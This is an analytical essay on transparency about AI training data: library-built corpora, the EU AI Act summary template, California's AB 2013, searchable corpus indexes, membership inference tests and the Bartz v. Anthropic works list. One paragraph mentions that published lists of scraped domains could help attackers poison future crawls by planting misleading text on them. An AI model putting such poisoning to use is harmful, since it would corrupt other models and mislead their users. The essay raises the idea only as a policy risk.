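Neither project follows the procedure that Jo and Gebru describe. Nobody appraised Harvard's books as training data, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the collection was never meant to give a balanced view of any topic. Pleias gathered what institutions had made available. Both corpora show how valuable it is that libraries had already selected and described the material and provided evidence of rights, but neither shows whether a developer could write a mission statement and collect material to fit it.

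They also leave the question of power unresolved. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the original Harvard release with unrestricted gifts, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues list Meta and the trading firm Jane Street as further funders of the second version. This arrangement falls short of the consortium of equals that Jo and Gebru had in mind, though it isn't evidence of interference.

### Size and age

Critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could train a leading model this way. Langlais and colleagues report that well-documented models of 2025 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, seven to eighteen times the size of Common Corpus, and they say Common Corpus is only large enough to train small models. Token counts vary with the software used (the full Harvard collection has between 248 and 311 billion), but too little to affect this comparison.

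Pleias trained two models on Common Corpus to show that it works. On a grammar test in many languages, the smaller model scored 77%, slightly above Google's comparable Gemma 3 model. The Pleias models did less well on two tests of everyday reasoning, scoring between 51% and 54% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. Most of the rival small models did little better, although the larger of two Gemma models reached 59%. The experiment shows that a model can learn grammar from the corpus, but it provides very little evidence about whether a capable model could be trained on it.

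Scanning more books would help only slowly. Harvard's volumes average about 246,000 tokens, so a corpus of ten trillion tokens would need about forty million similar volumes, not counting duplicates. Cargnelutti and colleagues hope that other libraries in the Google Books project will add millions of volumes.

The age of the books is the other difficulty. About 60% of the Harvard collection dates from between 1820 and 1920. Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured how well a small modern language model predicted the text of each book, in bits per byte (higher means less predictable). The median was about 2.5 for the seventeenth century, 1.4 for the middle of the nineteenth and 1.0 for the middle of the twentieth. Poor OCR of old type probably explains part of the difference, but some of it comes from changes in the language. A model trained only on such books would also have no information about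 the last several decades. That gap is the attraction of talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English from before 1931.

Defenders of curated corpora have two replies. The first is that library material can improve a corpus without making up all of it. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a big web dataset, and found that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. Books are also longer than most web pages, and the developers of the reasoning model K2-V2 used Harvard's books for that reason, as a source of long documents in the middle stage of training. This limited claim is convincing, but it gives up the larger one, that corpora should be built as archives build collections. Most of the corpus would still be scraped, and the archival method does not address that part.

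The other reply, from Bender and colleagues, concedes nothing. They argue that developers who can't document enough data for a very large model should build a smaller one, because size was never supposed to be the goal. The disagreement is then about whether the abilities of large models are worth the harm that undocumented data may do, which comparing token counts can't settle. Curated corpora have grown, though. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Common Corpus now offers.

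### Gaps in the archives

Archives are also an odd model of inclusiveness. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archives preserved the papers of governments and elites for most of their history, and began to document ordinary lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Some of what archives hold is still hidden from the public. Ingrid Mason of the National Museum of Australia wrote about this in March 2026 on the Collections as Data mailing list, in a discussion that Padilla (2026) had started with *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*. She had often learned of indexes and catalogues that institutions had never made public, sometimes to protect people's interests and sometimes out of "shame and inertia".

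Archives also leave people out, but their omissions are easier to find than a crawl's. Outsiders can read in an archive's mission statement whom it set out to document, see who is missing and start their own archive, as many minority groups in Britain have done since the 1970s. When a crawl leaves a group out, no rule explains the omission. This argument assumes that institutions publish what they know about their gaps, but only one of the thirteen heritage datasets that Dişli and colleagues assessed came with a discussion of bias.

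### Libraries that say no

On 9 January 2024 the National Library of the Netherlands (KB) announced that it was restricting commercial AI developers' access to its collections. According to its *AI statement*, the library changed its terms of use and took technical measures against commercial crawling of Delpher (digitised newspapers and books) and DBNL (Dutch literature). The KB objected that AI companies were crawling without permission and failing to respect copyright, name their sources or handle personal data responsibly. The restrictions would not affect academic research.

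This restriction is narrower than it looks, though it seems to retreat from the eleven-item checklist, whose first item is a licence for unrestricted reuse. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, an American group that favours wide access, had written that the KB refused material to commercial developers while giving the same material to GPT-NL, a Dutch model with government backing. Steven Claeyssens, a curator at the KB and co-author of the heritage datasheet, corrected him in the discussion that Padilla opened, and Hansen accepted the correction. Claeyssens wrote that any developer can have the KB's public-domain material, but none can train on the works still in copyright, because the KB's agreements with publishers allow it to put those works online only for private use and research.

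Works of that kind could never have had the open licence that the checklist asks for, so the KB's policy hardly contradicts the checklist. The misunderstanding is easy to forgive because the library announced restrictions on its "collections" without mentioning an exception for the public domain. Common Corpus also includes Dutch texts from Delpher, but its rule limits them to texts from before 1884.

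Harvard's release breaks the norm more clearly. Its books are in the public domain, at least in the United States, but the dataset came out under a noncommercial licence, which would fail the checklist. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe the launch terms as provisional and ask users for contact details so they can involve the community in the data's early use.

For some collections, the objection to open reuse concerns the sensitivity of the material more than copyright. Mason's museum is digitising a card catalogue with very sensitive information about First Nations people, and she doubts that a technology company will ever get it. She would like institutions to discuss mediated access, where users negotiate terms for particular material, as researchers already do for confidential data. Padilla, who leans towards openness, would still let communities withhold Indigenous data and oral histories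 from training. Jo and Gebru's account of consent allows for such refusals, because if people may decide how an archive uses their records, some will decide against AI.

Institutions have less freedom to refuse on their own account. KVAN (2026), the Dutch archivists' association, advises that an archive can't by itself reserve other people's works from text and data mining, the automated analysis that includes AI training. If the rights holder objects, the archive must honour the objection and post an opt-out signal, a machine-readable notice such as a robots.txt file. If the rights holder is silent, mining is lawful. Dutch rules on public information may also prevent an archive from reserving its own reports and metadata.

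The KB's experience also shows that careful developers give up data. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*, a notice from Europe's association of national librarians, explains that the KB supports the Dutch model because its developers, like the library, insist on lawfully obtained data. They asked which material they could use and used only that. Claeyssens has indications that large commercial companies crawled some of the copyrighted material anyway. If so, those companies got more from the library than GPT-NL did.

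## The case for a summary by type of source

The KB's curators suspect that AI companies took books the library had never agreed to share, and EU law now gives them a document to consult. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required every company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The library would learn from the summary what kinds of source a company used, and perhaps that one of the library's own websites was among them, but not which books. The European Commission, which wrote the form that companies must fill in, chose that level of detail deliberately, and many developers defend it.

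### The wording of the Act

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently detailed". Recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the Act's reasons, comes closest to explaining it. It says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections and giving a narrative account of the other sources. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. The recital also mentions the need to protect trade secrets.

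The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) bases its legal argument on this recital. The Commission argues that a duty to disclose individual works would go beyond the Act, which requires only a summary.

That is a fair reading of "summary", but the rest of the recital supports it less well. A list of book titles would be very long but not technical, and copyright holders are the only group the recital names. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, so the binding words are still "sufficiently detailed". The text allows more than one answer, and the Commission had to weigh interests to settle on one.

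The Commission counts several groups besides copyright holders among the summary's readers:

- people whose personal data may be in the corpus;
- businesses that build products on the model and need to judge how diverse its data is;
- researchers studying the model's limitations;
- customers and competitors who want to know whether a company trained on its users' data or on another model's output.

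A description by type is useful to most of these readers. A business choosing a model for Portuguese customers needs to know roughly how much Portuguese is in the corpus, which would be hard to work out from a list of ten billion web addresses. The case for categories is strongest for readers like this and weakest for an author with one book.

### Trade secrets, security and burden

The Commission wants to keep confidential both commercially sensitive facts about a company's sources and the precise way it curates data and trains on it. Companies therefore don't have to reveal their mixture of sources. Finding a good mixture takes costly experiments like the Olmo team's, which a rival could skip by reading the result in a public summary. An itemised list would reveal less, but a rival could still compare it with the public Common Crawl snapshots, see which pages the company's filters had kept,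 and try to build similar filters.

The European Parliament rejects this argument. In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, it asks for an itemised list of all the copyrighted content used in training, and asserts that identifying other people's content reveals no trade secret under EU law. It gives no reasons for this claim, yet it asks for a balance with trade secrets when it discusses records of crawling. Parliament is surely right about a single novel, because no competitor gains anything from learning that the novel is in the corpus, but the Commission's worry is reasonable for a list of ten billion pages. Trade secrecy is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing a complete list than against saying whether one book was used.

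Security is the vaguest of the reasons. Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), a policy paper from the German digital industry's association, warns that itemised disclosure could "potentially compromise security" but doesn't explain how. It is more specific about a proposal to let the EU's intellectual property office check whether a developer had used a particular work. The office would need lists of sources, deduplication logs, filtering rules and contracts with data vendors, and Bitkom fears that this archive would attract attackers. That is a good reason to be careful with a central archive of confidential records, but it doesn't apply to a published list.

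Publication might also make data poisoning easier, because someone who knew which sites a company copies could plant misleading text on them before the next crawl. But the Commission's form already requires a list of the most important scraped domains, which would be enough for such an attack. If the risk is serious, it is an objection to the Commission's compromise as well.

Industry groups complain most about the burden. When Parliament adopted its resolution, some of them warned of crippling costs for European firms, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026). Bitkom argues that developers can't itemise some third-party datasets, and that small firms would suffer most because they depend on public datasets. In criticising a related proposal, it also points out that copyright in the EU needs no registration. A developer therefore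 can't look up which of its billions of items are protected, so it couldn't reliably draw up the list that Parliament wants. It could list everything, protected or not, but that list would be longer and less informative.

For scraped websites, the 10% cut-off mainly protects confidentiality, and the argument that it reduces the burden on companies is weaker than it looks. A company must measure all of its domains to find the largest 10%, so publishing the other 90% would take very little extra work. Even the shorter list allowed to small firms saves them hardly any work, since they have to produce the same ranking.

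### The template, section by section

The template has three parts: general information, sources, and a few aspects of processing. It covers all training data, whether or not anyone holds rights in it, and every stage of training, including the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. Free and open-source models are not exempt. Developers do not have to report documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model continues to learn from them.

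The first part identifies the company and the model. The company also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the month it last acquired data. For each type of data, it ticks one of three size bands based on the amount left after filtering.

| Type of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
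| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The upper limit of the middle band for text is ten thousand times its lower limit. Harvard's books, Common Corpus and the Olmo 3 training mixture all fall in this band, although the Olmo 3 mixture is about 25 times the size of Harvard's books.

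The second part covers sources, and the amount of detail depends on how public they already are. Companies give the most detail about public datasets, which are compiled by a third party and free for anyone to download. They must name and link to each "large" one, defined as a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the company used, again after filtering. No company can therefore have more than 33 large text datasets, and most will have far fewer. A company that used only part of a large dataset explains in general terms how it chose that part. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

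Snapshots of Common Crawl count as public datasets, and the duty to list websites applies only to pages that the company, or someone acting for it, has scraped. So a developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl only has to name the snapshots, without listing domains. Outsiders can look up a site in the snapshots, but a developer may discard nearly all of the pages, as the Olmo team did, so finding a page there is weak evidence that a model trained on it. A developer that used a hundred snapshots could also treat each as a separate dataset, and each might then fall below the 3% threshold. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get round the rule, which presumably covers this case.

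Data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives gets the least detail. The company states only whether it has licensed any and ticks the types of data. The Commission argues that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them. That is true of a newspaper that signed its own contract, but an author may not know about a contract signed by a publisher or collecting society. For other private data, such as a collection bought from a broker, the company names a dataset only if the name is already public or the company is willing to publish it. Otherwise it describes the content in general terms.

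For pages that it scraped itself, the company provides:

- the names and purposes of its crawlers;
- how the crawlers behave, for instance whether they respect paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files;
- the months in which collection began and ended;
- a comprehensive description of the content and the types of website;
- the most relevant domains.

The template gives "websites of cultural heritage institutions" as an example of a website type, along with news sites, forums and government portals. A company could use that phrase without naming any museum. A museum's domain appears only if it is in the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a firm of that size that has scraped more than 20,000 domains lists only 1,000.

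The list gives only domain names of the form "example.com", so it shows the name of a large hosting platform but not the individual blogs on it. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that the template also doesn't specify whether companies should measure content by file size, tokens or something else. Measuring by file size would favour sites with many pictures, whereas counting tokens would favour text archives.

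For user data, the company states whether it trained on people's exchanges with the model or on data from its other products, and describes those products. If it used synthetic data, it names any models on the market that generated the data and gives some information about models that are not on the market, including its own. The last heading covers all other sources. Its examples include "self-digitised media", so a developer that bought and scanned a million books would describe them there in a narrative with no required level of detail, whereas Harvard supplied a record for each volume.

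In the short third part, the company states whether it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments on copyright, and describes how it respected opt-out signals, including those its suppliers handled. It also describes, in general terms, what it did to keep out illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. This last question expressly excludes filtering meant to improve the model. An EU summary would therefore barely cover filters like Olmo's, apart from the line on how the company selected from a large public dataset.

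### Deadlines, updates and fines

The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market. Companies whose models were on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps where information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided they identify and justify the gaps.

If a company trains its model further on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. WilmerHale points out that nobody has defined how much extra training triggers an update. If another company modifies the model enough to become its provider, that company describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original summary.

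The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the template properly, but not whether particular works are in a corpus. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that earlier in the year researchers had found few summaries to read.

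The Commission had kept the option of revising the template before enforcement began, and in March 2026 Parliament asked it to improve the template. It had not done so by July, when its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) restated the rules of July 2025 unchanged and promised to monitor how they work. Bitkom had argued for waiting, saying that nobody could yet judge rules that had applied only since August 2025.

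### An invented corpus

Suppose a large company trains a text-only model on 13 trillion tokens. The figures below are invented, and all are counts after filtering.

| Source | Tokens | What the company must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 7.2 trillion | Names, links, general approach to selection | Which sites and pages it kept |
| Public code collection | 500 billion | Name and link | Its share of the corpus |
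| A library's digitised books | 180 billion | General description | The library's name, the titles |
| Public set of academic papers | 120 billion | General description | The dataset's name |
| Own crawl of 2 million domains | 3 trillion | Crawler details, dates, types of site, 200,000 domains | 1.8 million domains, all page addresses |
| Licensed newspaper archives | 100 billion | "Yes" and "text" | The publishers, the terms |
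| A broker's little-known collection | 300 billion | General description | The broker, the dataset's name |
| Users' chats | 100 billion | "Yes", "text", the product | The amount |
| Text from the company's own unreleased model | 1.5 trillion | "Yes", "text", some information about the model | The amount |

The company ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens", as it would if the corpus were ten times as large.

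The public datasets total 8 trillion tokens, so the 3% threshold is 240 billion. The snapshots and the code are above it. The library's books, at 180 billion tokens or 2.25%, are below it, so the summary would describe this carefully scanned and catalogued collection only with a phrase such as "digitised historical books". Harvard's full dataset, at 242 billion tokens, would be almost exactly at the threshold. If the company first applied an English-only filter that removed half of that dataset, the summary would not name Harvard either.

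If the company leaves out Common Crawl, its public data shrinks to 800 billion tokens, the threshold falls to 24 billion, and the company must name the library's dataset, although it uses the same books as before. Whether a dataset must be named depends on its size relative to the other public data, not on a fixed amount. Heritage collections will often fall below the threshold, because even a collection that is large for a library is small compared with a web crawl.

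The 200,000 domains on the list probably account for most of the three trillion crawled tokens, since big sites hold far more text than small ones. A national library that publishes millions of newspaper pages could well be on it. The library would then know that the company had copied something from its site, but not whether it had copied the newspapers or only pages such as the opening hours. A small local museum would most likely be among the 1.8 million domains left off the list. If the developer were a small firm, the list would have 1,000 domains, one in every two thousand, and even the national library might not be on it.

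A novelist would learn less from the summary. Her website is too small to be on the list. If her novel was in the broker's collection, the summary might include "fiction" or "copyright-protected content" without naming the collection, and if her publisher licensed it, the summary would contain only the "yes". She could ask the company about her website. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions, but they don't have to.

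### California's twelve items

California reached a similar compromise in a different way, through Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, the law has applied to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering at least twelve items. The developer xAI has challenged the law in court.

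| AB 2013 | Nearest equivalent in the EU template |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public and known private datasets; top scraped domains |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Size bands |
| Types of data points | Types of content |
| Whether there is copyrighted, trademarked or patented data, or only public-domain data | Part of the description of some unnamed datasets |
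| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no for licences from rightsholders |
| Whether there is personal information | Part of the description of some unnamed datasets |
| Whether there is aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Measures against illegal content; selection from large public datasets |
| Period of collection, and whether it continues | Crawling period; latest date for the whole corpus |
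| Dates of first use in development | None |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes or no, with details of the models that generated it |

The Californian list covers more topics but requires less detail on each. It has no percentage thresholds or list of domains, and developers don't have to say how they treated opt-out signals. But they must describe their data cleaning and explain its purpose, which the EU template mostly leaves out. They must also give dates for all their datasets, not just their own crawls.

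Two of the more promising items are nearly uninformative for a scraped corpus. Copyright arises automatically, so any developer that has copied a few million recent web pages must answer that its data includes copyrighted material. It must also answer that the data includes personal information, since ordinary web pages are full of names. Because every large developer has to answer "yes" to both, the answers don't help consumers compare systems, which was the bill's stated aim, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*.

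The item on owners is also weaker than it sounds, because the law requires sources "or" owners, and whoever compiled a dataset of web pages seldom holds the rights in the pages. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a list of sources would be enough without showing who supplied which dataset. It says a single collective summary arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose.

An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. Ervin Cohen & Jessup read the change to a high-level summary as a sign that legislators accepted the argument that a developer's selection of datasets may be a valuable trade secret, which competitors could infer from a detailed account. Industry groups were not satisfied. The law firm Goodwin reports that the Business Software Alliance, for example, still saw a threat to proprietary information. Goodwin adds that developers who use other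 people's datasets may be unable to find out which licences apply or whose data is inside.

The final law has no provision on trade secrets, no definition of "high-level" and no compliance mechanism of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. It also doesn't set a format, whereas European readers can compare the same fields across two summaries.

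### Acting on a category

Six days after the Commission published its template, forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it. The *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) from IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, denies that the template will give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used. The practical objection is that a rightsholder who wants to sue, license or complain has to show that a company used a particular work, and a summary by category can't establish that.

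Bitkom replies that rightsholders misunderstand the mechanism, and sets out what they can do with a summary:

1. Look for their own domain or platform. If the company scraped much of the open web and their work was online without an opt-out signal, the company has probably used it.
2. Check the named public datasets with tools that index their contents.
3. Complain to the authorities, who can demand the company's more detailed technical documentation.
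4. Test the model itself for signs that it trained on the work, a practice that Bitkom describes as still emerging.

The first step works best for people who have no complaint. Bitkom assumes that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers AI training, a question that was before the EU's Court of Justice in July 2026. If the exception does cover training, a rightsholder who never opted out can conclude that a company probably used the work, and that it was allowed to. A rightsholder who did opt out may have a claim, but the summary gives only the company's own account of how it respects opt-outs.

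Checking the public datasets is more useful, at least for works in a dataset that the company names and used in full. A complaint may prompt the AI Office to look at a company's paperwork, but the Commission has ruled out work-by-work assessments, so the complainant probably won't learn whether the book was in the training data. Testing the model doesn't depend on the summary.

Still, people can act on categories. A library that reads a crawler's name in a summary can block that crawler right away. Someone who learns that a chat service supplies training data can change the settings or stop using it. Developers can provide this information without revealing trade secrets. However, these steps affect only future collection, and most rightsholders want to know about copies that a company has already made.

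The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the fairly modest claim that the template will make rightsholders better able to assess which types of content a company used and how far the company respected the conditions for lawful mining. In its answer to Parliament, the Commission repeats that the summary lets rightsholders exercise their rights "in an informed manner". It also promises to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help them get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights, which comes close to admitting that the summary doesn't provide this information.

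## The case for a record that outsiders can search

Rightsholders who want to know whether a company used a particular book, song or photograph need an item-level record, a list or index in which outsiders can look up a single work or page. Archives and libraries have long kept both general descriptions and item-level records. An archive's finding aid describes a group of papers, for instance "letters, 1890–1912, four boxes", which the reader then searches by hand. A library catalogue has an entry for each book, so a reader can quickly check whether the library owns it. The EU summary, like a finding aid, gives a general description, but nobody outside the company may examine the data it describes.

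Some researchers share the rightsholders' view. The think tank Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), doubts that even properly completed summaries would show people whether a company had used their data. In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme had already proposed that developers complement datasheets with a public tool for checking whether a given text was in the training data. They expected creators to use it to look for their own work, scientists to check whether their test questions were in the training data, and readers to investigate suspected plagiarism by a model.

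### Testing the model instead

If a company keeps no such record, or won't share it, an author can still test the model, as Bitkom suggests. The usual method is a membership inference attack, which measures how well the model predicts the author's text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the model was trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't convince a judge. The author would have to show that a model never trained on her book would be unlikely to produce the same result. She would need versions of the model trained without the book, which would cost far too much even if she knew the rest of the training data. Some researchers use texts written after the model's training ended as a comparison, but those may be harder to predict simply because they concern later events. Unpublished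 drafts don't work either, because reviewers and fans quote the published book and a model can pick up its wording from them.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three other kinds of proof. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. If the model then assigned the real number a higher probability than any other possible number, the odds of a coincidence would be one in a billion. Publishers can also watermark their text. Both precautions have to be in place before a crawler copies the text, so they can't help a writer whose book is already in circulation. She can still try to make the model reproduce long passages, which is convincing if it works, but a failed attempt shows very little because models don't memorise everything they train on.

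### Searching the full text

An index of the entire corpus is the most informative kind of record. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one based on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about forty steps for a trillion tokens. The index needs seven bytes per token, or 70 terabytes for a corpus of ten trillion tokens. The team indexed five trillion tokens from four public corpora, and on one of them the system could count a phrase's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds.

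Compression makes such an index much smaller. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a structure common in bioinformatics to reduce the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single large server, and they estimate that 1,500 such servers could index the whole of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, in 19 hours. Searching the compressed index is slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a long passage.

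With such an index, a novelist can type in a sentence from her book and see which documents contain it. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace starts from the model's output instead. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain, it works in several steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
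3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance.

For one version of the institute's OLMo 2 model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. Most of the web documents come with a link to the original page.

Users can easily read too much into a match. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned the phrase from many places, and Liu and colleagues warn that the documents shown did not necessarily cause the output.

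Exact matching also fails when somebody has changed the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than fifteen tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, because each renamed variable broke the match and left short fragments that occur in many programs. A paraphrase or translation of a novel would leave even less to match.

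### Addresses and fingerprints

A list of web addresses is much simpler and reveals no text, but searching it for one address misses copies at others. If a newspaper article also appears on an aggregator's site, a developer that removes duplicates, as the Olmo team did, may keep the aggregator's copy and drop the original. The newspaper would then not find the article under its own address, even though the corpus contains it. A lookup by domain has the same weakness.

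Marone and Van Durme's tool checks the text itself without publishing it. They split each document into consecutive 50-character chunks and run each chunk through hash functions, which turn text into numbers that are hard to turn back into text. These numbers determine which bits are switched on in a compact table called a Bloom filter. When someone enters a passage, the tool hashes every 50-character stretch of it and checks whether the corresponding bits are on.

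Any exact copy of at least 99 characters contains one complete chunk, so the tool will detect it. About one in a thousand stretches that are not in the corpus will match by accident, but longer copies produce chains of matches, and three accidental matches in a row should occur only about once in a billion tries. The filter for the Pile, a public corpus, takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing code, reports a similar filter for the model's training data. The model's developers also released a full search index so that users can follow up a match.

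The filter alone can't show where a match came from, and a single altered character stops a chunk from matching. If OCR software misread one character in fifty at random, about 36% of the chunks would still match. A novel of half a million characters would then have more than three thousand matches, but a four-line poem could easily have none.

Hashing also does little to keep text secret when there are few possibilities to try, as Marone and Van Durme acknowledge. Someone who knew the standard wording of a company's contact page, for example, could test telephone numbers until one matched.

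### The works list in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The best-known record of the individual books an AI company copied came out of a lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic objected that working out which books it had downloaded and who owned them would be "a litigation nightmare", according to the *Order on Class Certification*, the July 2025 ruling that let the authors sue on behalf of others.

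Judge William Alsup certified a class covering two of the pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had downloaded a catalogue with each of them, and the *Order on Fair Use* lists title, author and ISBN among the fields. He left out a third collection, Books3, which had mostly just file names. MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) quotes his explanation that its books had "fewer fields of metadata" and less complete files, which made titles and authors too hard to identify. Poor cataloguing therefore kept authors whose books were only in Books3 out of the class.

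The catalogues for the other two also had errors. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) points out that the court faced the problem of determining who owns the rights in large numbers of books, which had troubled mass digitisation projects for three decades.

Anthropic gave about seven million files to the authors' lawyers, who matched them with ISBN databases and US Copyright Office records, as Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains. This produced a list of 482,460 works that anyone can search by title, author, publisher or ISBN. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91% of them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). People do act on this kind of information, though it helped that each work was worth about $3,000 before fees and that the administrators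 had contacted owners directly.

The court approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. In November the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still offered the lookup and said the first payments should go out in the week of the 23rd.

The list is far from complete, with about one work for every fifteen files Anthropic downloaded. Duplicates explain part of the gap, but to be listed, a book also needed a timely US copyright registration and either an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that these requirements exclude many foreign editions and most stories in anthologies. At least two Italian publishers joined others in asking the court to widen the list, but it refused.

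A novelist who finds her book on the list still doesn't know whether a model was trained on it. The case covered downloads regardless of what Anthropic did with them afterwards. The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic says neither library was in the training corpus of any language model it has released commercially.

The lawyers could make the list only because a lawsuit gave them access to the files. This kind of inspection is thorough, but somebody has to sue first, and the public sees only what the parties agree to release. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its copies, except any it has a legal duty to preserve, so outsiders will have little to check the list against.

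### A right to ask

The US Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let copyright owners ask about their own works without suing. An owner would file a draft subpoena with a federal court clerk, along with a sworn statement that she believes in good faith the developer trained on her work. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge's review. The developer would then have to promptly hand over copies of her works from the training data, or records that identify them with certainty.

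The bill also tries to prevent abuse. An owner can't ask about other people's works or pass on what she receives without authorisation, and a court may penalise requests made in bad faith. The sponsors modelled the procedure on one for internet piracy, according to the Office of Senator Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025).

If a developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the developer copied the work unless it can show otherwise. The bill doesn't require developers to keep records, but a company without a searchable index would have to go through its corpus for each request or accept the presumption. Building an index would probably be cheaper. The presumption covers only copying, so the company could still argue that the copying was lawful.

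Congress has not passed the TRAIN Act. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it in July 2025, and the House version went to the Judiciary Committee on 22 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the White House wants the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, and has asked Congress not to interfere. The bill doesn't address that question, so it doesn't seem to conflict with the White House's position.

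In the EU, a rightsholder can ask an AI company about its training data, but answering is voluntary. The European Commission recommends that companies say whether they scraped and used protected content from a domain missing from their published summary, not whether they used a particular work. An author whose novel was on a pirate site would have to guess which site to ask about. The recommendation sets no deadline for a reply. For disputes, the Commission points to mediation and the courts.

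### Objections and replies

At $3,000 a work, the liability revealed by a searchable record could ruin a developer that had copied millions of pirated books. Rightsholders can fairly reply that this is a reason to have one. But a voluntary record exposes the companies that publish it and leaves less candid rivals safe, and the treatment of Books3 suggests that poor records can reduce a company's liability. Requiring every developer to keep and disclose records would remove most of the advantage of secrecy and poor record-keeping.

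Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace can make personal details, copyrighted text and abusive content in the training data easier to find. A full-text index open to everyone would let a stalker search for a name. Hashed lists reduce this risk considerably, and people can check them on their own computers without sending their details to anyone else.

Indexing is cheap by the standards of companies that train large models, as Xu and colleagues' figures show. Dealing with people costs more. The settlement's administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 for each work on the list, although that includes tracing and paying the owners, which a simple lookup wouldn't involve.

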